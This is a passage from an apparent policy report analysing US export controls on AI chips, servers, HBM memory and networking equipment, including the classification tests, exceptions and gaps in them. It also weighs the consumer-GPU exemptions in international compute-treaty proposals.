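Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule didn't change the technical limits, and Holland & Knight list neither NAC nor ACA among the exceptions it removed. But the rule did narrow the use of these exceptions. Its new licence requirement for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies is based on end use, so it overrides both. A gaming card with a TPP above 4,800 would need a licence if the exporter knew it was going to such a data centre, but a card just below 4,800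 would not, because the requirement applies only to items on the list.

Adding five countries to the licence requirement may create another inconsistency, because the ACA exception, in its 2024 wording, covers only country groups D:1 and D:4. Under that wording, a fast gaming card could go to Vietnam without a licence but not to Malaysia, unless the buyer was American.

### The RTX 4090 and its slower version

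NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, is close to the 4,800 limit. NVIDIA advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that to 660.5 trillion and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 5,284, so the card meets test .a.1 whatever its density. If BIS accepts that the card isn't for data centres, an exporter can send it to China under NAC or to Vietnam under ACA.

NVIDIA instead launched a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, advertised at 1,177 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 4,708, and its density is 7.7 on the same die of about 609 square millimetres. It would fall under paragraph .a if it were a data-centre chip, but the entry does not cover it because it is a gaming chip. An 11 percent cut in speed thus removed the requirements for a notice, a wait and a purchase order, while the card kept the same 24 gigabytes of memory.

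The L40S uses the same die design. Its TPP is about 5,860, only 11 percent above the RTX 4090's, but it needs a licence because NVIDIA sells it for servers.

### Evidence of design and marketing

An exporter has to show that a chip is neither designed nor marketed for data centers. § 740.8 requires a data sheet or other documentation but doesn't rank the kinds of evidence. It also doesn't specify whose marketing counts. For example, a server company might advertise machines full of gaming cards that the chipmaker markets only to gamers.

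Product pages are the most direct evidence of how a chip is marketed, but they are also the easiest to change, and the company that writes them has an interest in whether the chip is exempt. Licence terms are somewhat better evidence because they bind the buyer. NVIDIA's licence for its GeForce gaming drivers, for example, has for years barred use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. But a seller can easily add such a clause, and it shows only how the seller wants buyers to use the chip, which may differ from how they use it.

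Physical features are better evidence of what a card was designed for. An RTX 4090 is three slots thick and has its own fans, which makes it awkward to pack into a server. Data-centre cards are usually thinner and have no fans, relying on the server to blow air through them. Workstation cards fall in between. NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in a workstation edition, a lower-power workstation edition meant for machines with up to four cards, and a server edition. All three have 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100's 80, so memory size doesn't distinguish them. Their TPP is well above 4,800, so whether an exporter can use NAC or needs a licence depends on the edition. The lower-power edition could be used in a data centre, but that doesn't determine whether it is exempt.

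Exporters normally classify their own products, so BIS does not have to review the evidence before export for chips with a total processing performance below 4,800. It sees the evidence only if it asks or if the exporter requests a ruling.

Chip factories often have to classify a chip before anyone has written a product page. They must presume that advanced logic chips fall under paragraph .a and are for data centres, which also rules out NAC and ACA. A low transistor count can overcome the presumption, but the RTX 4090's chip has about 76 billion transistors, far too many to qualify, so the treatment of a large gaming chip depends on its designer's status. After the November rule, the other routes available depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight point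 out that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized". A new Israeli company's purely gaming chip could be treated as a data-centre chip unless BIS had already approved the company.

### Why BIS asks about purpose

Before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the test, it heard complaints that its 2022 rule was too broad. One commenter estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of components and other items, each needing marking, analysis or other handling. Another warned that companies unsure of the rules would refuse lawful sales. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's concern that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations and said it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible.

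These arguments support a narrower rule, but they don't show that it should depend on how a chip is marketed. BIS's later explanation is more specific, though a bit strange. In April 2024, BIS called the items eligible for the exceptions "less sensitive" and said they were not advanced-node chips. Yet its own definition of an advanced-node chip includes logic with non-planar transistors, which the RTX 4090 has. BIS actually distinguished chips by their market rather than by how they are manufactured.

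A laboratory could apply a purely technical test, but it is hard to find a measurement that separates consumer and workstation chips from data-centre chips. Arithmetic speed does not distinguish the RTX 4090, a consumer chip, from the L40S, which NVIDIA openly sells to data centres. The speed of direct links between chips does distinguish the RTX 4090 from the H100. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, while an RTX 4090 is limited to about 64 through its PCIe slot. But the L40S has no faster link than the RTX 4090, so a test based on link speed would exempt it too.

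The purpose test doesn't cover more gaming cards with a total processing performance below 4,800 as they get denser. But it treats nearly identical chips differently, and the seller produces most of the evidence. Combining it with a technical test seems better than using either alone. BIS could keep the purpose test and list physical features, such as fanless cooling for server racks, that create a presumption of data-centre design.

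### Where researchers draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer GPUs and central processors. This makes treaty enforcement more manageable, because their approach relies partly on security features that older and general-purpose chips lack. But the exemption is hard to reconcile with their own standard that every chip able to contribute to a violation must be controlled.

Whether the omission matters depends on the treaty. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the one by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 16 H100s. That equals the TPP of 48 RTX 4090s, and a large gaming café might own that many. Two other proposals start regulating at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 150 and 1,500 RTX 4090s at 8-bit precision. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better hardware and training methods that need less communication to make consumer GPUs more useful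 for violations.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove to outsiders how the chip has been used, or block uses that break a rule. They conclude that consumer GPUs could probably be exempt, even though they consider the best gaming GPUs "not dramatically less powerful" than data-centre ones and arguably better value.

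The conclusion assumes that states and large companies would mostly avoid consumer chips, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would quickly notice large-scale use. It also assumes that there are too few consumer GPUs for anyone to stockpile enough of them unnoticed, that training very powerful models across many home computers will probably never be feasible, and that small groups couldn't get the weights (the learned parameters) of the most dangerous models. Aarne and Petrie also make the exemption conditional on reasonable efforts to limit the chips' use in large clusters and to prevent stockpiling. They mention, as one option, a small tax on high-bandwidth networking or on chips that can run any software, which would favour restricted devices such as game consoles.

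The stockpiling claim doesn't come with a number of cards, but one of the suggested checks lets us calculate how likely a stockpile of a given size is to be discovered. Authorities could ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. If they check a fraction p of all cards and someone has secretly bought n, the chance of checking at least one of that buyer's cards is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one card in 1,000 checked, a buyer of 48 cards has a 5 percent chance of discovery, a buyer of 1,500 has a 78 percent chance, and a buyer of 15,000 is almost certain to be found. These figures assume honest paperwork. The check therefore works well against large stockpiles but is nearly useless at the 16-H100 threshold.

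### Older data-centre chips

A treaty would also have to deal with accelerators made before it required special hardware. Aarne and Petrie propose registering those above a comparatively low performance threshold, since the register would cost little and governments could extend oversight later if the chips proved more dangerous than expected. The register would begin with a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. Owners might then return some chips for retrofitting.

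They expect the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of these chips and already keep records for export controls. Hidden government data centres would remain possible, but they think the missing capacity could shrink until it was comparable to that of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

This looks optimistic next to the public figures. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to an owner, though it attributed 1.12 million of them to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the others and leave about a million unaccounted for. Chips are also harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch had identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites. A census with legal powers should do much better than researchers using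 public documents, but it would depend on governments reporting their own chips truthfully, which is what a treaty partner would most want to check.

### How much capacity goes unrecorded

The total computing power in consumer cards is large. Market researchers put sales of desktop graphics cards at about 35 million in 2024. If five years of sales at that rate are still in use, with an average TPP of 1,000 (close to that of the popular RTX 4060), the total is 175 billion TPP, or about 11 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half the number of AI chips in Epoch's count, though many of those are faster than an H100. The average TPP is a guess and could easily be off by a factor of two.

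Most of this capacity is useless for frontier training because it sits in separate homes. Machines that train a model together must exchange corrections to its parameters. A full set of 16-bit corrections for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second needs about three hours to send that, while a 400-gigabit network card in a DGX H100 needs roughly three seconds. Training can take many thousands of such exchanges. Newer methods exchange data much less often, so Aarne and Petrie's phrase "unlikely to ever be feasible" seems too strong. Even so, a card with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold only a small part of a large model.

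A stockpile in one building is the more serious case. At 450 watts each, about 22,000 RTX 4090s could run on 10 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the machines. Satellites reliably detect data centres above that level. The cards' combined TPP equals that of about 7,400 H100s. In training, each card can perform about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, since gaming cards slow down when they add up results at higher precision. If the cluster achieved 30 percent of that speed, which is optimistic without fast links between cards, it would perform just under 10^25 operations in 100 days.

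That total is about nine times the training limit of 10^24 in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, roughly equal to the 10^25 limit in another proposal, and about a hundredth of the 10^27 limit in two others. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at several times 10^26. Leaving out gaming cards is a serious omission for a treaty with a limit of 10^24, but it is reasonable for a rule aimed only at the frontier, where the million or so untraced accelerators are a much bigger gap.

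The exemption also matters more for running and modifying finished models than for training new ones. Four RTX 4090s together have 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could get this much computing power, and rely on keeping the weights of powerful models away from them. That can't work for models whose developers have already published the weights. They also say that recalling millions of gaming cards would be impractical.

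## Boards, servers, memory and minor parts

Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits, but few companies ship an H100 as a loose chip. Most H100s ship on a module, and many leave the assembly plant inside a finished server. This affects licensing because the EAR generally treat a complete machine as one item. Under a long-standing interpretation in the regulations, an exporter of a machine doesn't need separate licences for its normal components, unless someone built them in to evade the controls. Spare parts shipped separately get their own classification.

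A control on chips alone might have let the same chips leave the country inside servers. When BIS introduced its AI chip controls in October 2022, it included "computer commodities that contain such ICs", so a board or server is controlled if it contains a controlled chip.

### Containment under entry 4A090

Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain an integrated circuit above the limits in 3A090. An electronic assembly is a set of connected electronic parts that performs a function and can be replaced as a unit. An H100 module and the larger board that holds eight of them are both electronic assemblies, and the DGX H100 built around that board is a computer. An exporter can classify all three with a parts list and the chip's data sheet.

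The limits apply to each chip separately. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than that of one H100, but no single H20 meets any of the tests. Entry 4A090 therefore leaves out the server with eight H20s and covers a server with one H100 and seven empty positions. This makes classification easy, since an exporter needs only one set of figures for each type of chip, but a server's status indicates little about its computing power.

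The rules also cover some products that contain a controlled part but have little to do with AI. A shop that sends a gaming computer with an RTX 4090 to China has to use License Exception NAC for the whole machine, just as it would for the card alone.

It is less clear how the rules treat larger items that contain computers. Some companies sell prefabricated data centres, which are shipping containers with racks, power equipment and cooling already installed. Such a container holds computers but isn't obviously a computer itself. The sensible reading is that the exporter must classify the racks inside it, because the interpretation about normal components can hardly apply to 500 servers in a shipping container. A drafter could settle the point by covering "any item that contains" a covered chip, but that wording would also cover a car with a fast enough driving computer.

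### From a general phrase to the .z paragraphs

Many servers are already on the control list for reasons unrelated to AI. Almost every modern server can encrypt data, for example, and the list has separate entries for products with encryption. If an exporter stopped after finding the encryption entry, an AI server could have the same licence conditions as an ordinary one.

The 2022 rule handled this with a general phrase. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described it a year later, the controls extended to "any other item on CCL" that met or exceeded the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. The CCL, or Commerce Control List, has several hundred entries, so in principle an exporter had to check the chips in every listed product, including machine tools, cameras and navigation equipment. In October 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with a paragraph ending in ".z" in each of nine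 entries. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) lists the nine entries, and the table adds each entry's main subject.

| Paragraph | Main subject of the entry |
|---|---|
| 3A001.z | Electronic components |
| 4A003.z | Digital computers and their assemblies |
| 4A004.z | Computers of unusual design, such as optical computers |
| 4A005.z | Systems for delivering or controlling intrusion software |
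| 5A002.z | Products with strong encryption |
| 5A004.z | Equipment for defeating encryption |
| 5A992.z | Mass-market products with encryption |
| 5D002.z | Encryption software |
| 5D992.z | Mass-market encryption software |

An exporter now finds the product's ordinary entry first. If that entry has no .z paragraph and the product isn't a computer, assembly or component under 4A090, the check ends there. If the entry has a .z paragraph, the exporter compares the chips in the product with the limits. A server in 5A992 that contains an H100 belongs in 5A992.z and needs a licence wherever the H100 would.

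Suppose a distributor sells 5,000 listed products, 2,000 of which fall under the nine entries. The change removes the other 3,000 from the check. The remaining 2,000 probably include most of the electronics, because 5A992 alone covers a wide range of laptops, phones and network equipment. The distributor can clear most of them quickly, since an ordinary laptop chip has a TPP far below 1,600. But someone still has to know which chip is in each product, and a supplier may change chips without changing the model number.

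BIS described the old control inconsistently. In its summary of the 2023 rule, it said that the .z paragraphs replaced the phrase about performance parameters, but in its reply to a member of Congress, it said that they replaced a broad control on all items containing "advanced-node ICs". The second description is much broader, since a good phone, for example, has an advanced-node chip but only a small fraction of the TPP in 3A090. Exporters who followed that description would have had far more products to check, which may help explain the complaints about tens of millions of affected items.

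A list of named entries is easier to apply than a general phrase, but it can miss some products. Radar, drones and navigation systems have their own entries, none of which has a .z paragraph. If a manufacturer put a covered accelerator in one of these products, only the product's existing controls would apply. That is probably acceptable for military-grade radar, which already needs a licence for many destinations, but more doubtful for a lightly controlled product. The gap is narrow because 4A090 still covers accelerator modules shipped separately.

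The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a related rule for software keys, the codes that unlock a product or renew its licence. A key that unlocks software has the same classification as the software. A key that unlocks hardware is classified under the corresponding software entry, so a key for a 5A992 device falls under 5D992, and a key for a 5A992.z server would presumably fall under 5D992.z. A supplier can therefore make a controlled export by emailing a code to the owner of a server that left the country years earlier.

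### A part shipped alone

When a server is controlled because of its accelerators, its other parts, such as fans, do not become controlled just by being in it. A fan shipped alone needs some other basis for control, such as an entry that describes it or one that covers parts for a certain kind of product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its guidance that an entry that doesn't use the term "parts" doesn't control parts generically, but it can still list a specific item that is a part. The agency's example is entry 1A005 for body armour, which has no general control on parts but lists certain hard armour plates, which are parts of a vest. By the same reasoning, 3A090 covers an accelerator, although it is part of a server, because the entry describes it.

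An entry that covers parts generally usually limits them to those "specially designed" for the controlled product. The EAR define this term in two steps, which exporters call "catch and release". The definition is more elaborate than the ordinary meaning, which is that an engineer had the product in mind.

Paragraph (a) of the definition catches items in two ways. An item falls under (a)(1) if its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance or function described in the entry. It falls under (a)(2) if it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed product, which covers nearly everything in the machine, including the screws. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, (a)(1) is mainly for complete products and materials, because (a)(2) catches most parts.

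Paragraph (b) then releases parts and the other minor categories if they meet any of six conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Complete list of Key terms used in the CCL Order of Review* gives the wording of the early conditions. Paragraph (b)(1) releases a part if the government has formally determined that it belongs in an entry paragraph that doesn't contain the term "specially designed", or in no entry. Paragraph (b)(2) releases fasteners, washers, spacers, springs, bushings, grommets, insulators, wire and solder. It does so "regardless of 'form' or 'fit'", so even a screw with a unique thread that fits only one server is released.

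The release in (b)(3) covers a part with the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as one used in a product that is or was in production. That product must be either absent from the list or in an entry controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which restrict exports to a few destinations. A part's form counts as equivalent if it was changed only to make the part fit. For example, an ordinary power supply is still equivalent if its manufacturer moves the mounting holes so that it fits an AI server, but not if the manufacturer also doubles its output.

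The remaining releases depend on what the developer knew. For example, (b)(5) releases a part developed for general purposes, with no particular product in mind. Exporters who rely on these releases need documents from the time of development. A company selling its own parts can manage this, but it can be very hard for a dealer in second-hand hardware who has had no contact with the developers.

### Which AI hardware entries use the term

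The agency's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) tells exporters to review the definition of "specially designed" only when the paragraph they are applying contains that term. Entry 3A090 covers chips by their performance and by whether they are "designed or marketed" for data centres, which is a different test. Entry 4A090 covers products by what they contain. No release applies to an H100 module, so an exporter can't argue that it is exempt from control because an unlisted machine contains an equivalent module.

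Base's *Computers*, an online copy of that part of the list, shows that the headings of the older computer entries 4A001, 4A003, 4A004 and 4A005 do use the term "specially designed". Entry 4A994, for less powerful computers, also covers "specially designed" parts and components, but Base's *Classification Details* lists anti-terrorism as that entry's only reason for control. A custom part for an AI server can therefore be connected to the control list through 4A003 even though 4A090 does not cover it.

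The EAR put the release for fasteners inside the definition of "specially designed", so it applies only to entries that use that term. People sometimes treat it as a general exemption for small things, and in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters not to take it out of context. If an entry named a certain kind of nut plate without using "specially designed", the release would not apply. To exclude minor hardware throughout a treaty or reporting law, drafters should put the exclusion in its general definitions.

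A list of excluded minor parts also has to be specific enough to apply. "Wire" clearly covers a reel of copper, but it is less clear whether it covers an assembled cable with a connector at each end and a chip inside one of them. The EAR release names wire and solder rather than "small or cheap parts". This avoids arguments about price, but borderline items like the cable have to be assessed under the other releases.

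### De minimis content

The EAR apply to goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and some foreign-made products with American parts. They don't cover a foreign-made product if its share of American content is below a threshold called the de minimis level. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* gives the general levels as 25 percent of the product, or 10 percent for sanctioned destinations.

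That summary leaves out an important detail, which is that the calculation counts only controlled American content:

De minimis share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ total value of the foreign-made product

Content is controlled if it would need a licence to go to the product's destination. A German machine worth $1 million might contain $300,000 of ordinary American motors and $60,000 of accelerators that need a licence for China. Its controlled share for China is 6 percent, because the motors don't count. The share is zero for a country where the accelerators need no licence.

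A percentage-of-value test makes some sense for ordinary goods. It spares foreign manufacturers from asking the US government about every product with an American part, and gives them less reason to avoid American parts. For AI hardware it measures the wrong thing, because an accelerator's performance doesn't depend on the price of the product that contains it. If a foreign company sells a complete data hall for $120 million, mostly ordinary servers and storage, with 1,000 American H100s worth $25 million, and the hall counts as one product, the American share is 21 percent and the hall is exempt. If the same H100s are sold in servers worth $36 million, the share is 69 percent, although the aggregate TPP is about 15.8 million in both cases.

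The data-centre control of November 2026 would apply to the hall. It requires a licence to supply covered items to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight quote a note in the rule under which reexporters and transferors "may not rely on the de minimis provisions" if they have reason to know of such a use at any point in the development, production or use of the foreign-made item. Reexporters ship goods from one foreign country to another, and transferors transfer them within a country. The note covers reexporters and transferors because exports from the United States fall under the EAR whatever their content.

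Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the authorities look through the foreign product to the American items in it. The provision has precedents. The EAR already denied de minimis treatment to fast foreign-made computers containing certain American chips, not counting memory chips, when they went to certain destinations. In December 2024, BIS also denied it to some chipmaking equipment.

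That equipment rule shows how far a control based on a product's contents can reach without a performance limit. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes a control on foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American integrated circuit, however simple. BIS also told exporters to presume that all such equipment contains one. In Mondaq's view, the two provisions together cover virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. A commodity chip worth a few dollars can therefore bring a machine worth many millions under the control. BIS evidently wanted that result for chipmaking equipment, which few companies make, but the same rule for computers would cover almost every computer in the world. The November control avoids this because the only components it considers are chips and computers that the list already covers.

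The term "U.S.-origin" could still cause confusion, because TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's accelerators in Taiwan. BIS reaches such chips mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or tools. That rule has no percentage test, and Morrison Foerster note that the November rule kept its worldwide scope for advanced computing. A foreign server could therefore fall under the EAR even if it has no American parts. To work out why, a reseller would have to find out where the chip was made as well as what it can do.

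### Memory as a commodity

The 32 memory modules in a DGX H100 contain ordinary DRAM, and buyers can get such modules from many makers and dealers. Three firms make most of the DRAM chips as well as the HBM, so the chips are less of a commodity than the modules. But billions of DRAM chips go into phones, cars and televisions each year, so regulators would learn almost nothing about AI from counting DRAM shipments.

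HBM uses the same basic memory cells in a different arrangement. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies and connect them vertically through the silicon. A base die links the stack to the processor through more than a thousand data connections, compared with 32 for a typical graphics memory chip. The stack sits within millimetres of the processor, so the connections can be short.

US controls on AI hardware at first concentrated on processors. In December 2024 BIS extended them to HBM, which it described as providing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM part. Even a four-week delay can give buyers time to stockpile a small, valuable component. In 2023 BIS argued that delaying its first chip controls by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts.

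### The density limit for HBM

Paragraph .c of entry 3A090 covers HBM by bandwidth per unit of area:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

The paragraph covers memory with a density above 2. The area used is that of the stack, or of the package if the stack is inside one. A memory chip doesn't have to follow the industry's official HBM standard to be covered, so renaming a product or changing its connections would not take it off the list. The table uses typical speeds and approximate dimensions.

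| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | In 3A090.c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server module (DDR5) | 38 | 4,100 | 0.01 | No |
| Graphics memory chip in an RTX 4090 | 84 | 168 | 0.5 | No |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes |
| HBM2E stack | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Yes |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Yes |
| HBM3E stack | 1,200 | 110 | 10.9 | Yes |

Bandwidth density, measured per square millimetre, separates HBM from graphics memory better than total bandwidth would. The 12 memory chips on an RTX 4090 together supply about 1,000 gigabytes per second, more than one HBM3 stack, but they take up about 2,000 square millimetres, so they have to sit around the processor on a large board. The effect of a limit on total bandwidth would also depend on whether the exporter counted chips one at a time or by the box, whereas density is the same for any number of chips.

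Current HBM stacks are also so far above the limit that small differences in measurement don't affect how they are classified, though the limit's exact position does matter for HBM2, an older product. An HBM3E stack would need a package of 600 square millimetres, almost as large as an RTX 4090's processor, to reach a density as low as 2.

The main weakness of paragraph .c is that it sets no minimum size or speed. It has nothing like the TPP floor that keeps phone chips out of the density tests for processors. Stacked phone memory with 200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth on 90 square millimetres would have a density of 2.2, so the paragraph would cover it. No popular phone has memory like that today, but manufacturers are working on wider and faster memory for running AI on phones. A drafter could add a minimum bandwidth per package before the problem arises.

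### HBM inside a finished processor

A note to the entry excludes packages that combine HBM with a processor if their dominant function is processing. An H100 is therefore classified as a chip under paragraph .a, and the exporter doesn't have to classify its memory separately. This avoids counting the same memory as both a part and a product.

Every HBM stack has some logic in its base die, so a note that excluded all "memory packaged with logic" would have released all HBM. BIS kept stacks in the paragraph if the attached logic serves only as a control interface for the memory. This distinction worked well for older generations, whose base dies did little else. Memory makers now plan customised stacks with more functions in the base die, and exporters will eventually have to decide whether a product is memory with added computing functions or a processor with a lot of memory. "Dominant function"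 is a poor criterion for this decision because it doesn't specify whether to compare area, power or something else.

The exclusion more immediately affects chips below the processing limits, such as the H20. Paragraph .c does not cover the 96 gigabytes of HBM inside an H20, though it would cover the same memory as loose stacks.

There is a reasonable argument for treating loose HBM differently from HBM in finished chips. A finished chip has a fixed combination of memory and processing power, and the other paragraphs let BIS limit the processing power. A buyer of loose HBM can combine it with a processor of any speed, including one that American rules never covered. Removing HBM stacks from a finished package is difficult and can destroy them. The argument is less convincing for a rule meant to limit the running of AI models, though, because the H20 is good at that task thanks to its memory.

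### License Exception HBM

The December 2024 rule also created License Exception HBM, which exempts some of the memory covered by paragraph .c, but only if its density is below 3.3. In practice, only some of the older HBM2 qualifies. A faster version of HBM2, with 307 gigabytes per second on the same 92 square millimetres, has a density of 3.34 and does not qualify. HBM3 has more than twice the maximum density.

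The company that designed the finished package must also buy the memory directly. This excludes dealers who buy stacks for resale and gives the exporter a customer whose need for memory is easy to estimate. If each package uses four stacks and the designer plans to make 10,000 packages, it needs 40,000 stacks plus some spares, and the exporter would have reason to question an order for 80,000.

Many designers hire another company to do the packaging, so the memory may go to a plant that neither the designer nor the memory maker controls. In this case, the exception appears to require the companies to compare the quantity shipped with the quantity received and report any differences they can't resolve. This takes little extra work because the companies already keep both numbers for billing.

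Comparing shipments with receipts detects losses in transit but not losses inside the plant. Suppose a memory maker ships 40,000 stacks and the plant receives 39,990. The plant delivers 9,500 finished packages with four stacks each, which accounts for 38,000. The other 1,990 may be in stock, in packages that failed their tests, or somewhere else. A plausible failure rate of 5 percent would explain nearly all of them. To rule out diversion, an inspector would need to see the failed packages or proof of their destruction. All 1,990 stacks would fit in a suitcase, so checking only shipments against receipts gives limited assurance.

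### Why the data-centre control leaves out HBM

The November 2026 control covers entry 3A090 except paragraph .c, together with 4A090 and the related .z items, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms. Loose HBM falls under paragraph .c, so the control does not cover it, but separate controls on that paragraph still apply to HBM exports to China.

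This exclusion seems right for that rule. Data centres buy finished accelerators, not loose HBM stacks. A stack also has no TPP, so it would add nothing to the 12 million threshold. Including HBM would have required memory sellers to investigate data centres they don't supply. Memory inside a covered accelerator can still go wherever the accelerator is allowed to go.

The same exclusion would be a mistake in a rule about manufacturing. An inspector who wants to know how many accelerators a country can make should count HBM carefully, because a shortage can delay chips that are otherwise complete. If each accelerator needs six stacks, a supply of 600,000 stacks caps production at 100,000 accelerators, however many processor dies the country has.

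### One shipment worked through

Suppose a repair company in the United States wants to send five things to a customer in China: an H100 accelerator, a circuit board of the type that carries an H100 but with no chips on it, a heat sink, a loose HBM3 stack and a box of screws.

| Item | 3A090 or 4A090 | "Specially designed" part of an older entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 accelerator | Yes, by performance | Not needed | Licence |
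| Bare board | No, it contains no covered chip | Possibly | Depends on the releases |
| Heat sink | No | Possibly | Depends on the releases |
| Loose HBM3 stack | Yes, 3A090.c | Not needed | Licence; too dense for the exception |
| Box of screws | No | No, released by (b)(2) | No licence under these entries |

The accelerator and the memory are easy to classify from their data sheets. The screws are easy to classify too, even if the manufacturer made them only for this server, but they could still need a licence if the customer were under sanctions.

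The board and heat sink are harder to classify. Eight H100s have an adjusted peak performance, the 64-bit measure in the older computer controls, of about 80 weighted teraFLOPS. That is a hundred times the 2008 limit. The limit has risen since, but a server with eight H100s may well still be fast enough to fall under 4A003. If it is, a board or heat sink for that server could be a "specially designed" component, and the repair company has to look for a release.

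The board might qualify under (b)(3) if the same bare board also carries an H20 in a server that is in production and controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, because it would then be equivalent to a board in a lightly controlled product. The H20's very low 64-bit speed makes it plausible that the server is controlled only for those reasons. A heat sink shaped for a hotter accelerator might not qualify, because nobody uses it with anything else. Whether it then needs a licence depends on which reasons for control apply to components under that heading, and they may be lighter than those for the server.

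If the company instead bolts the heat sink and the accelerator to the board, the assembly falls under 4A090, and one licence covers all of it, including the heat sink, board and screws as normal components. Only the loose HBM stack remains a separate item. When a technician in China later needs another heat sink, the company again has to classify it on its own and find out what its designers intended, possibly from a supplier that no longer has the records.

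## Networking equipment

The accelerators in a training run all work on one model, so they have to exchange data constantly. A rule can therefore control network equipment directly, cover chips based on their link speed, or use the links between machines to define which of them form one cluster. US rules have used all three approaches, and each has become outdated.

### Why training needs fast links

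The simplest way to train on many accelerators is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every step, the accelerators average their corrections to the parameters, and none can start the next step without the average. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 gigabytes of corrections, so if a step takes ten seconds, each copy has to send at least 14 gigabytes (112 gigabits) per second for the exchange to keep up with the calculation.

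A large model doesn't fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers also split the model itself. Several accelerators can split each multiplication and combine their results before moving to the next layer. Large models have dozens of layers, so even short waits for these results add up. Alternatively, each group of accelerators can hold several consecutive layers and pass on only its final results, which creates much less traffic.

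Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the shortest links. Inside a DGX H100, each accelerator exchanges 900 gigabytes per second with the others through NVLink, NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip connection. Between servers, a 400-gigabit network card sends 50 gigabytes per second over InfiniBand, a network type developed for high-performance computing, or over Ethernet, which offices and homes also use. Between sites, the speed depends on how much fibre capacity the owner has, and distance adds about five milliseconds of delay per 1,000 kilometres.

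Chipmakers usually quote the speed of chip links in gigabytes per second and add both directions together, whereas network makers quote gigabits per second in one direction. An H100's 900 gigabytes per second is therefore 450 each way, or nine times the speed of a 400-gigabit network card. Comparing 900 with 400 directly would give a ratio of only 2.25. A limit on link speed has to specify the unit, whether it counts one direction or both, and whether it applies to one link or to all of them together.

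### Paragraph 4A003.g

Paragraph 4A003.g of the US *Commerce Control List* (eCFR, August 2026 version) covers equipment "specially designed" to aggregate the performance of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 gigabytes per second (16 gigabits per second) per link in one direction.

NVIDIA's *Firmware Compatible Products* lists InfiniBand connections at 100, 200 and 400 gigabits per second, so even the slowest is six times the limit. Each connection combines two or four parallel lanes, and the slowest lane runs at 25 gigabits per second, which exceeds the limit even if "link" means a single lane. The limit for computers in the same entry has kept up better with hardware, rising from 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS in 2008 to 70. A DGX H100, at about 80, still exceeds it.

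With nearly all modern cluster hardware above the speed limit, classification depends on the equipment's purpose and on a note to the paragraph. The note excludes four things:

- internal interconnection equipment, such as backplanes (boards that connect other boards) and buses
- passive interconnection equipment
- network access controllers
- communication channel controllers

A lower-tier paragraph, 4A994.j, has the same exclusions but a limit of only 80 megabytes per second, and it doesn't require the equipment to aggregate performance. It controls equipment only for anti-terrorism reasons, so it affects few destinations.

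Paragraph 4A003.g is much less strict than the controls on accelerators. It applies mainly for national security reasons, but License Exception GBS lets exporters send the equipment without a licence to a large group of countries that does not include China. If the equipment also contains a chip above the AI limits, it moves to 4A003.z.2 and exporters have to treat it like an AI computer. Few products are likely to contain such a chip. Some switches can add up corrections as the data passes through, but they do far too little arithmetic to reach a TPP of 1,600.

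### Switches, cards, modules and cables

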